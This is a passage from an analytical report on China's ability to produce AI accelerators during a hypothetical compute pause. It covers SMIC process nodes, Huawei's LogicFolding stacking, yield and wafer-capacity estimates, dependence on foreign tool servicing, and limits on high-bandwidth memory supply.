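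The shorter cell would also require tighter wiring above it. The pitch of the third metal layer would have to shrink from 40 to about 35 nm, which is too fine for SADP, so SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning. The second layer would probably need it too, unless SMIC gave up its three-to-two ratio of wires to gates. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own, but expect the combination to be harder and take longer than the move from N+2 to N+3.

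N+5 would cut the gate pitch to 53 nm and the cell height to 170 nm, giving a density of 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC would have to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which requires thinning the wafer and aligning new structures with the transistors on the other side. Without power lines on the front, the pitches there could be slightly wider. N+5 would match the density of the faster, less dense version of Intel's 18A, but at a much higher cost.

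A denser process may not give a holdout more computing power. N+4 would fit about 22 per cent more transistors on a wafer than N+3. If its extra exposures added more than 22 per cent to the machine time per wafer, a fab limited by its lithography machines would print fewer transistors in a year than it would with N+3, even before counting lower yields. A denser chip would still save scarce memory and packaging, because each package would do more arithmetic. But a state that wanted the most total computation might do better to keep running N+3, or even N+2, and work on raising yields.

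### Stacking logic

Huawei can no longer shrink transistors as fast as its rivals, so it proposes to stack them and to measure progress by how far it can cut signal delay. It announced the stacking method, LogicFolding, in May 2026 as part of what it calls the tau scaling law. Tau (τ) is the time a signal takes to travel along a chip's critical paths.

LogicFolding splits a circuit between two dies and joins them face to face, so signals that used to cross long wires travel only a few micrometres to the other die. The fab presses two finished wafers together and heats them until the oxide surfaces bond and the facing copper pads fuse. He Tingbo reports a pad pitch of 1.5 micrometres, which gives about 50 million vertical connections, of which 10 to 15 per cent carry signals. Huawei did the bonding with 40nm-generation tools, so this step needs no leading-edge lithography. TSMC's roadmap set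 a pitch of 6 micrometres for 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (2026). Huawei's finer figure comes only from its own paper. The consultant Ian Cutress called tau scaling "a repackaging of what the industry has always done".

The first product with LogicFolding is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in a folding phone in September 2026. The Chinese reviewers Geekerwan had a laboratory cut one open, and the semiconductor researcher Kurnal published photographs of both dies. The upper die holds most of the computing circuits, and the lower one mainly cache and external connections. Kurnal's analysis suggests that SMIC made the upper die on N+3 and the lower on N+2, according to *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026), an article on the Russian site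 ixbt.com. Huawei has not named the process.

Huawei says that transistor density rose from 155 million per square millimetre in the previous Kirin to 238 million in the new one, a gain of 53.5 per cent. It divides the transistors in both of the new chip's dies by the area of one, because one sits on top of the other. Each die measures about 120 mm², so the chip contains about 240 mm² of silicon, some 70 per cent more than its flat predecessor. Dividing by the area of both dies gives a density of 119 million, lower than the predecessor's 155 million. If Huawei's figures are averages for the whole chip, the new Kirin has about a third more transistors than the old one.

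The same method of counting would also raise the figures for Huawei's rivals. Ahmad and Wagner applied it to AMD's MI450X accelerator, which stacks a die from TSMC's 2nm generation on one from its 3nm generation, and got 460 million for 2026. Huawei's roadmap, which they converted to their measure, reaches 295 million in 2031.

Huawei's case for LogicFolding is stronger on power. By He's measurements, the Kirin 9050 Pro's NPU, the part of the chip that does AI arithmetic, uses 66 per cent less power than its predecessor at the same speed. The energy of each operation rises with the length of wire the circuit charges and with the square of the voltage. Huawei lowered the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, and (0.55 / 0.85)<sup>2</sup> = 0.42, so the lower voltage alone saves 58 per cent. The rest of the saving is consistent with wires about 20 per cent shorter, which is the reduction He reports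 for typical cores.

The lower voltage depended on extra silicon. Huawei gave the new NPU four large cores instead of one large and two small, and with more cores working, each can run at a slower clock and a lower voltage. The NPU's total area across both dies grew by 150 per cent. A flat chip with that much more silicon could have achieved much of the same voltage reduction, so stacking accounts for only part of it.

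At full speed the NPU performs 70 trillion operations per second, compared with 29 trillion for its predecessor. Geekerwan measured the new NPU at 68 trillion. It is 2.4 times as fast as its predecessor but uses 2.5 times as much silicon. LogicFolding therefore gives a phone a faster and more efficient chip in a smaller space, but does little for a country limited by the number of wafers it can print.

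Stacking may also lower yields. When a fab bonds whole wafers, it cannot discard faulty dies first, so a good die can be bonded to a bad one. If 80 per cent of the dies on each wafer worked, only 64 per cent of the pairs would. Smaller dies help because each is less likely to contain a defect. Huawei reportedly puts the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones, which may be a sign of production trouble, according to Ixbt.com. Huawei says that the series is in mass production and that its 2027 chips are ready, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

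Huawei plans to bring LogicFolding to its AI accelerators around 2030, starting with the Ascend 990, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Heat will be a harder problem in accelerators than in the Kirin. The Kirin stays cool because Huawei runs it below full speed. At full speed, its main blocks give off more heat per square millimetre than those of the flat chip. Training keeps an accelerator busy for weeks, and running it below full speed would mean using more chips to finish in the same time.

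## How many working chips the factories turn out

SMIC can print 7nm-class dies with DUV machines, but many of the dies do not work. The number of accelerators that a fab's wafers become depends on five quantities:

accelerators per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ logic dies per accelerator

Die and wafer dimensions determine how many dies fit on a wafer, and teardowns show how many logic dies an accelerator contains. Chipmakers keep their yields and how many wafers they process secret, so analysts have to estimate both.

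### From wafer to working die

A stray particle or a misplaced line can ruin a die. If such defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of dies that escape them is

yield = e<sup>−(die area × defect density)</sup>

Defect density is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, so the product in the exponent (die area times defect density) is the average number of defects on a die. On a line with 0.2 defects per cm², a die of 665 mm² (6.65 cm²) has 1.33 defects on average, and 26 per cent of such dies have none. A die of 400 mm² has 0.8 on average, and 45 per cent have none.

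Large dies also waste more of the wafer's round edge. For a standard 300 mm wafer and a die area A in square millimetres, a common approximation is

dies per wafer ≈ π × 150<sup>2</sup> ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

This gives about 80 dies of 665 mm² or 143 dies of 400 mm².

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 665 mm² | Good dies per wafer | Yield, 400 mm² | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 41 | 67% | 96 |
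| 0.2 | 26% | 21 | 45% | 64 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 11 | 30% | 43 |

The yield formula is rough. Real defects tend to cluster, which spares some large dies that the formula counts as lost. Designers can also build spare cores into an accelerator and switch off the faulty ones. But the formula leaves out faults that spoil a whole wafer, such as a badly aligned exposure.

### Why Huawei moved to smaller dies

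Both die sizes in the table are from Huawei chips. The Ascend 910B has one large compute die, which Tom's Hardware gives as 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or about 665 mm². The 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, joins two of these dies. The Ascend 950 also has two dies, but each is about 400 mm². Epoch AI considers yield the likely reason for the smaller dies, because the 950 depends much more heavily on SMIC, while many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

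At 0.2 defects per cm², one wafer supplies enough good dies for ten 910Cs or 32 Ascend 950s. Each 950 contains 40 per cent less logic silicon, but a wafer of 950 dies still yields 82 per cent more working silicon in total. The smaller die's advantage falls to 40 per cent at 0.1 defects per cm² and rises to almost 140 per cent at 0.3. Huawei also moved from N+2 to N+3 when it adopted the smaller die, and the newer, harder process probably has more defects.

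The drawback of smaller dies is that each package does less arithmetic than it would with larger ones on the same process, so Huawei needs more packages and more memory for the same total. But Epoch AI calculates that most of the fourfold gain Huawei plans by the Ascend 970 in 2028 must come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Each piece added to a package makes it more likely to fail. If each of six pieces had a 2 per cent chance of ruining the package, 11 per cent of packages would fail, and the good dies inside them would be lost.

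Die size also explains why TechInsights appeared to reverse its view. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), it judged N+3 unsuitable for data-centre chips because their dies are much larger than those of phone chips. In *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026), it held that smaller dies with advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields. At 0.3 defects per cm², the formula gives a yield of 66 per cent for the Kirin 9030, which measures about 140 mm², and 30 per cent for a die the size of the 950's.

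### What the yield reports measure

SMIC has not confirmed any of the yields reported for its advanced lines. The Financial Times has published figures from unnamed industry sources, and Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* repeats one from early 2024. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes two estimates from mid-2025, one by Krish Sankar of the broker TD Cowen and one by the consultant Sam Wang.

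| Date | Source | Subject | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Financial Times, unnamed sources | SMIC's 7nm line | Under a third of TSMC's |
| February 2025 | Financial Times, unnamed sources | Huawei's AI chips | Close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier |
| Mid-2025 | Sankar, from supply-chain contacts | SMIC's 7nm line | 60–70%, up from under 40% in late 2023 |
| Mid-2025 | Sankar | SMIC's "5.5nm" pilot line | Under 20% |
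| Mid-2025 | Wang, calculated | 7nm-class: phone chip, medium and large accelerators | 46% down to 25% |
| Mid-2025 | Wang, calculated | 5nm-class: the same three chips | 36% down to 15% |

These figures describe different things. "Under a third of TSMC's" is a ratio, so converting it to a percentage yield requires a figure for TSMC. If TSMC's yield is the 80 per cent that industry insiders call usual, the result would be less than 27 per cent.

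Sankar was discussing Huawei's phones. If his 60 to 70 per cent yield applies to a phone chip of about 140 mm², the formula implies 0.25 to 0.36 defects per cm². A 665 mm² die from the same line would then yield only 9 to 18 per cent, far below the 40 per cent that the Financial Times reported for AI chips. Spare cores and clustered defects might explain part of that gap. The newspaper's sources may instead have been counting finished accelerators, some of which contained dies from TSMC.

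Wang's more detailed model gives a yield of 46 per cent for his phone chip and 25 per cent for his largest accelerator. If those chips are about the size of Huawei's, the formula would give less than 3 per cent for the accelerator, based on the phone chip's yield. His model probably includes losses that affect dies of every size, or defects that cluster.

The N+3 figures matter most for a holdout, but they are the least reliable in the table. Sankar's figure is for a pilot line, and Wang's is a calculation for a process of that class. Both date from before SMIC made N+3 chips in volume, and yields usually rise with production. For a 400 mm² die, a yield range of 15 to 45 per cent is reasonable. The low end is Wang's worst case, and the high end assumes 0.2 defects per cm².

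### How many wafers

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, puts SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It describes these numbers as conservative.

Other estimates are lower. Sankar put SMIC's 7nm capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month in mid-2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to raise 7nm and 5nm output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which also implies a starting point near 20,000. The same article puts total capacity at 22nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. SMIC could reach 60,000 at 7nm and below only if it made almost nothing on the coarser processes included in that total. The SemiAnalysis figures therefore look like the upper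 end of the range, and 20,000 is a cautious lower bound.

Combining these two ends with the two ends of the yield range gives the number of Ascend 950s SMIC could make in a year if it made nothing else, assuming 90 per cent of packages work.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Yield, 400 mm² die | 15% | 45% |
| Good dies per wafer | 21 | 64 |
| Accelerators per year | 2.3 million | 21 million |

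Chip output differs by a factor of nine between the two cases, but even the lower figure is large compared with a single training cluster. The logic dies for 100,000 Ascend 950s would take about 3,500 wafers at the higher yield and 10,400 at the lower. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would produce those wafers in five to 16 days.

Patel and colleagues make a similar point but overstate the monthly output. They write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would produce only 1.6 million even if every die worked. At a yield of 26 per cent, they would produce about 420,000 working dies a month, or five million a year, so the claim would be right if it said "per year".

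### Who else wants the lines

SMIC ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity across all its processes in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028 (Global Times, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

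The 7nm-class lines have many customers. Sankar estimated that Huawei had secured about 15,000 of SMIC's 20,000 wafers a month in mid-2025, but Huawei also makes phone processors there. Patel and colleagues explained that Ascend dies got a fairly small share because small phone chips yielded better and made more business sense. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) count 15 rival designers that also want capacity. The Chinese GPU designer MetaX says its C600 entered mass production in May 2026 on an entirely domestic process, according to Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum*.

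Analysts disagree about whether this shortage limits Huawei. Patel and colleagues argued that memory would replace SMIC as the bottleneck by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI also treats memory as the limit in 2026. The Russian site ixbt.com, in *Huawei не способна удовлетворить спрос даже внутри Китая*, reports without naming a source that Huawei dropped plans for wider exports of its AI chips because SMIC cannot meet demand even inside China. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would take 5 per cent of SMIC's lines in the high case and 46 per cent in the low case. In the low case, with phones and 15 rival designers competing for the rest, Huawei could well be short of both wafers and memory.

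If China made frontier training its priority, it could order SMIC to drop other customers. The harm to China would depend partly on what the coalition still sold it. Oppo and Xiaomi have their phone chips made at TSMC, so China could cut Huawei's phone output without running short of phones, unless the coalition stopped selling phone chips as well. Patel and colleagues also believe that TSMC unknowingly makes server processors and network switches for Huawei, which orders them through shell companies. If that supply ended, SMIC would have to make them on some of its own lines.

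### Eight months from wafer to accelerator

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC takes about three months for similar processes. The extra steps of multipatterning explain part of the difference.

A long production cycle does not by itself reduce monthly output. Once the pipeline is full, a line that starts 20,000 wafers a month finishes 20,000, minus any it scraps. With an eight-month cycle, the line holds about 160,000 unfinished wafers, compared with 60,000 for a three-month cycle.

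With an eight-month production cycle, a holdout that switched its lines to accelerators on 1 January would get the first extra ones in September. Accelerators finished during 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, when its capacity was smaller. Long cycles also slow learning, because engineers can inspect wafers partway through but know the final yield only when the dies are complete. In two years, they can run three full trials in sequence with an eight-month cycle, compared with eight trials with a three-month cycle.

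### Hua Hong and Huawei's own plants

Until 2026 SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make 7nm chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is now licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, on government orders and against its own wishes.

Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali is preparing a 7nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai, which now makes 22nm and 28nm chips. Huali plans to reach a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Three of those sources said Huawei was helping, and one said the GPU designer Biren was already preparing a prototype on the line. Reuters could not establish the line's efficiency or its main equipment suppliers. DIGITIMES reported that in May the US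 Commerce Department sent letters to several large toolmakers to try to stop Hua Hong's 7nm work.

A few thousand wafers a month would add 5 to 25 per cent to SMIC's output, depending on which estimate of that output is right. The transfer of the process may matter more for the future, because other fabs with immersion machines could adopt it too, though the extra exposures would somewhat reduce their output.

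Huawei's own plants could add much more, but the evidence is thinner. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that fabs they believe to be Huawei's could together outproduce SMIC by 2026. Tom's Hardware describes two plants dedicated to Huawei, whose ownership is unclear, that could exceed SMIC's comparable lines once fully running. In September 2025, however, Huawei still relied on SMIC for all its high-volume chips.

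### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's accelerators are poor evidence of what Chinese fabs can do, because many of the accelerators contain dies made in Taiwan by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 under US export controls, but Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei still obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of those controls.

Huawei got TSMC dies through other companies. In October 2024, Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip TSMC made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. A later teardown of Huawei's 910C also found TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the same die analysts had examined in October 2024, and that it had since halted production and sales.

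Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so those shipments needed at most about 2.2 million dies, all of which could have come from the TSMC stock.

Huawei also used dies made by SMIC, and Tom's Hardware has published images of one from a 910B. The 910B therefore exists in Chinese-made and Taiwanese-made versions, and a buyer cannot tell from the name which one they have. Sales of the 910B and 910C are not a measure of SMIC's yield or output, and a model trained on them did not necessarily run on Chinese-made chips.

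According to SemiWiki, Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all, with both totals including dies already in stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign-made dies that year.

The Ascend 950 is a cleaner test of Chinese chip production because its compute dies use N+3, a process that TSMC does not run. The dies must therefore come from SMIC or from a Chinese fab that has learned SMIC's process. A holdout could keep using accelerators it had already built with TSMC's dies, but any replacements would have to be chips like the 950.

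## How long the factories can run without foreign tools and parts

The output estimates for SMIC assume that its lines keep running. A coalition could stop selling China new machines and also withhold the parts, engineers and chemicals that keep the existing ones working. Chinese fabs do not publish their stocks of parts and chemicals, and most public estimates of how fast the lines would deteriorate come from people with a stake in the debate over export controls.

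### What a DUV line uses up

A ban on new sales alone would take years to cut Chinese chip output, because Chinese fabs have already bought large stocks of foreign machines. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+, reports that they bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), American Affairs' survey of the Chinese chip industry, estimates that SMIC owns enough ASML scanners to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, more than the high estimate of its current capacity. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*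 (2026).

The existing machines need constant upkeep. The discharge chamber and optics of the scanner's laser wear out, as do the seals that hold the water under the lens. Engineers must also recalibrate the moving stages and the lens so that successive exposures line up, and multipatterning tolerates little misalignment. Every exposure also uses photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer, and adds wear to the etching, deposition and measurement tools.

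The table shows where these supplies come from. American Affairs is the source for the Chinese suppliers.

| Item | Main foreign sources | Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | Netherlands, with Japan far behind | 28nm-class machine in tests at SMIC |
| Scanner lasers | United States, Japan | Reportedly Keyi Hongyuan, for the domestic scanner |
| Photoresist | Japan | In development; a priority for state funds |
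| Etching tools | United States, Japan | AMEC and Naura, in volume use |
| Deposition tools | United States, Japan | Naura, in volume use |
| Measurement and inspection | United States, Japan | Domestic tools exist; share unclear |

Photoresist may be the most urgent problem. It usually keeps for six months to a year in cold storage, so a fab cannot stockpile several years' supply. Japan has used this kind of leverage before, when it tightened licensing in 2019 for photoresist and two other chipmaking materials sold to South Korea. If Japan cut off China completely and Chinese suppliers could not fill the gap, the advanced lines could stop within about a year, even if their scanners still worked.

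### Who can stop the servicing

The Netherlands can probably already stop much of this supply and support. ASML has had to reapply for Dutch licences to ship DUV equipment to China and to support machines already there, according to American Affairs. In September 2024 the Dutch government also took over from Washington the licensing of two widely used immersion scanners, the 1970i and 1980i, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X that draws on ASML's disclosures.

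The MATCH Act would use American pressure to cut Chinese chipmakers off from foreign tools and servicing. As introduced in April 2026, the bill covered every plant run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to the office of one sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts (2026). Under the March draft of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), the US would ask allies to require licences for all servicing at such plants, "with a licensing policy of denial". If diplomacy failed, Washington would impose its own controls on foreign machines. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives the Senate's deadline as 150 days, extendable by up to 90, and notes that the restrictions cover repairs and software updates.

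In early December the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Negotiators had softened one provision, so toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. That change would matter little in a pause, because a coalition that wanted to end servicing could refuse permission.

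The US rule on remote access to computing power, released on 16 November, also tightens controls on foundries and packaging firms, but none of the main provisions that National Law Review lists covers chipmaking machines. Japan has required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. It is unlikely to go much further, according to American Affairs, because China can withhold rare earths. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop the MATCH Act from passing, according to Zhang. A coalition would need the cooperation of both governments, although they might accept tighter controls for a joint pause than for an American trade measure.

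On 13 November, SMIC's co-CEO Zhao Haijun told investors that equipment was taking longer to arrive and that some delivery dates were uncertain, according to the Taiwanese site UDN's *中芯國際聯合CEO趙海軍開金口 示警2027年半導體產能緊缺*. He blamed a tight global supply chain and said the delays would not affect this year's expansion. He spoke three days before the new US rule came out. Some orders take more than 24 months, according to 24-ore's *SMIC*, an Albanian account of a Reuters report. SMIC's interim results, *2026年中期業績公告* (2026), list shortages of spare parts, software and service support as risks, but the same list includes lawsuits and currency movements, so it is weak evidence that parts are running short.

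### How output would decay

Without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+, which gives no source for the figure. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, claims the bill could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Both figures are best treated as guesses.

YMTC, which has had no American equipment or servicing since 2022, is the closest thing to a real test. It replaced its American suppliers with AMEC and Naura and kept operating. American Affairs credits it with a fully domestic production line, but this is hard to reconcile with the report that YMTC stockpiled ASML scanners, unless the description leaves out lithography. This suggests that Chinese fabs can survive the loss of American etching and deposition tools. It is much weaker evidence about scanners, because ASML could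 still service those. YMTC also makes flash memory, which relies more on etching deep stacks of layers and less on printing very fine lines.

The order in which tools fail would probably depend on how hard their parts are to replace as well as how fast they wear. Plasma quickly eats away the inner parts of etching machines, but these parts are fairly simple, and Chinese firms make complete etching machines. Scanner lasers and seals wear more slowly but are harder to copy. Measurement tools may last longest, but without reliable measurements a fab will struggle to correct a scanner that has drifted. Such drift would affect SMIC's advanced lines first, because their finest layers tolerate the smallest errors.

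As scanners age, they print fewer wafers and each wafer yields fewer good dies. If the scanners processed 20 per cent fewer wafers and the yield of a 400 mm² die fell from 45 to 30 per cent, the number of working dies would drop by 47 per cent.

If output halves at regular intervals after the cut-off, all future production adds up to about 1.44 times the halving time in years, multiplied by the starting annual output. The last column applies this to the low case for SMIC, in which its lines could make 2.3 million Ascend 950s a year if they made nothing else.

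| Output halves every | Output left after three years | Total future output, in years at the starting rate | Ascend 950s, low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 1.4 | 3.3 million |
| 2 years | 35% | 2.9 | 6.6 million |
| 4 years | 59% | 5.8 | 13 million |

Even at the fastest decay rate in the table, the factories would make enough logic dies for 33 clusters of 100,000 accelerators, with half of those dies coming in the first year. A holdout that lost ASML's servicing could therefore still build a large cluster if it had the memory to go with the dies, but the loss would limit how far it could expand later and how long it could replace worn-out chips. The table does not apply to a sudden halt, such as a fab running out of photoresist.

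### Stripping machines for parts

A holdout could also take parts from some scanners to keep others running. There is more scope for this if the advanced lines need few scanners, and rough arithmetic suggests that they do. A scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour and running at half that rate would make about 100,000 exposures a month. If each N+3 wafer requires 50 immersion exposures, SMIC would need 10 scanners to process 20,000 wafers a month and 30 to process 60,000.

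China has at least 340 DUV machines. If half are immersion models and 30 of those serve the advanced lines, the other 140 could supply parts. They would last between four and five years even if each of the 30 used up a whole machine's worth of parts every year.

In practice the supply would be smaller. Not every part fits, because scanner models differ, and old donor scanners have worn parts. Moving a scanner to another fab means taking it apart, reassembling it and testing it for months. ASML's engineers would normally help with this work. Fabs also prefer to print the critical layers of a wafer on the same scanner, because each lens distorts the pattern slightly differently.

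Many of the donor machines would come from plants that China needs. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28nm chips, which are widely used in cars and consumer electronics, according to the Hindustan Times. CXMT also uses immersion scanners to make memory, so stripping its machines for parts would help sustain logic die production but reduce the supply of the HBM those dies need.

### China's own immersion machines

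China has been trying for years to build a replacement for ASML's immersion scanners. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long its main lithography company, was due to finish a 28nm-class machine in late 2022. The first one reached SMIC in the summer of 2025, according to American Affairs. A newer company, Yuliangsheng, has since taken the lead on immersion scanners, and SMIC was testing one of its machines in early 2026. Some reports say a large share of the machine's parts are Chinese, but the percentages depend on what counts as a part, and the companies have not published enough data for anyone to check them.

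Kwang and Lee report that China "is said to have begun" mass production of immersion machines, but they do not name the maker or say how many it has built. The Malaysian analyst Samirul Ariff Othman told them the question was now whether China could make the machines reliably and reach competitive yields. The evidence so far therefore shows that a Chinese machine is being tested, but the claim that Chinese scanners fill a production line remains unproven.

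A 28nm-class scanner could still help a 7nm-class fab by printing the coarser layers that need only one exposure. SMIC could then save its ASML machines for the fine layers, which would slow the decay.

### SiCarrier

SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by the Shenzhen government and closely tied to Huawei, owns half of Yuliangsheng. SiCarrier focuses on tools for 7nm and below, and says most of China's advanced fabs are using or testing its tools. American Affairs could not verify its scale, revenue or customers, and considers AMEC stronger in etching and Naura stronger in deposition. Both firms have longer records than SiCarrier. AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024, and Naura reports about 3,000.

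SiCarrier's products have fallen short of its publicity. Before an exhibition in Shenzhen in October 2025, a city official's video raised hopes of a major surprise, and rumours spread that it might involve EUV. The design software SiCarrier promoted that month was for circuit boards, which are much easier to design than chips.

### The EUV prototype

The machine that Reuters described in December 2025 could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government aimed to have working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. American Affairs says it is highly likely that the team has made some EUV light, but the industry observers it consulted had seen no independent proof.

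Old DUV machines can supply some parts of an EUV scanner, including the stages, wafer-handling equipment and some control software, but not the optics. Glass absorbs EUV light, so an EUV machine needs mirrors in a vacuum, and the molten tin that produces the light can contaminate them. A fab would also need new photoresists and nearly flawless masks. The leading makers of the machines that write such masks are Intel-owned IMS Nanofabrication and Japan's NuFlare.

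In the most optimistic timetable in American Affairs, Huawei and its partners make small volumes of chips with EUV by 2027. The journal calls this scenario speculative, because it rests on unverified reports that SiCarrier received a prototype in early 2025 and has been building a production process around it. Even if the reports are true, a few chips from a trial line would add little to SMIC's output. A holdout could not count on EUV before 2030, and perhaps not for several years after that.

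### Do controls slow Chinese toolmaking or speed it up?

Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argued in October that the MATCH Act would help China develop competing machines sooner, according to Zhang. ASML has a strong interest in this argument because it expects about 20 per cent of its sales this year to come from China, but there is evidence for the claim. Before October 2022, Chinese fabs had little reason to risk their yields on inferior local tools. Once the United States restricted their usual suppliers, they had to use AMEC's and Naura's machines in production, and both firms learned from the experience. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, the Hindustan Times reports.

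Ending ASML's servicing could also pass skills directly to a Chinese company. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted in the same article, expects that the unserviced scanners would probably end up with Shanghai Aishengna, which hopes to make its own scanners. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China and backs the MATCH Act, thinks selling the machines helps Beijing anyway. He told a Dutch newspaper that China would use them to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, according to IO+. Some Chinese observers whom the Global Times consulted in November unintentionally supported his side when they called the switch to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls. If they are right, further controls would do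 little to speed up the switch.

The evidence that export controls speed up Chinese toolmaking is strongest for etching and deposition, where China already had capable companies. It is much weaker for lithography, where SMEE missed its target date by about three years. Cutting off scanners and their servicing would therefore hurt China where it is slowest to find substitutes.

If a pause lasted only a few years, the number of scanners in China at the start would probably matter more than how quickly its toolmakers learned. That number has more than doubled since the end of 2023, and each further year of sales adds machines that a holdout could run or strip for parts.

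## Memory as the tighter limit

An AI accelerator needs both logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and in 2026 Chinese fabs can make far more logic dies than China has HBM for. Even in the low case, SMIC could make enough logic dies for 2.3 million Ascend 950s a year if it made nothing else. The HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to have in 2026 would equip only about 750,000 accelerators, and more than half of those depend on a stockpile of foreign HBM that should run out this year.

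### Why arithmetic units wait for memory

Logic has improved faster than memory for years. Engineers call the resulting delay the memory wall, and memory makers developed HBM to get around it, according to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*

A model with 50 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each has 50 GB of weights. An accelerator with a memory bandwidth of 4 TB per second takes 12.5 milliseconds to read them all, and when it generates a single text, it must do so for every new token. The arithmetic for each token is only about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, which takes 0.1 milliseconds if the accelerator's peak is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

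Memory limits pre-training much less, because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and reads the weights only once for all of them. With 8,000 tokens, the forward pass alone takes 0.8 seconds of arithmetic, while reading the weights still takes 12.5 milliseconds. A chip that generates text can also spread each reading of the weights over many texts by writing them at once. This helps only up to a point, because each text has its own store of intermediate results, which the chip must read again for every token.

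Memory capacity matters as well as speed. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 2.8 TB, the whole memory of 22 accelerators with 128 GB each. Training also has to store the intermediate results that the backward pass reuses and running statistics on each weight, so it needs several times as much memory.

### How a stack is made

An HBM stack is made of DRAM dies, the same kind of memory that ordinary computers use. The maker etches tiny vertical holes through each die, fills them with copper, and grinds the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres. It then cuts out the dies and stacks eight or twelve of them, bonding them with very small solder bumps. The generations in use, from slowest to fastest, are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4.

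The stack is fast because its connection to the processor is wide. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* reports over 1,000 wires between one HBM3E stack and the chip it feeds. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires that dense, so the memory and the logic share an interposer, and each stack has to sit right against the edge of a logic die.

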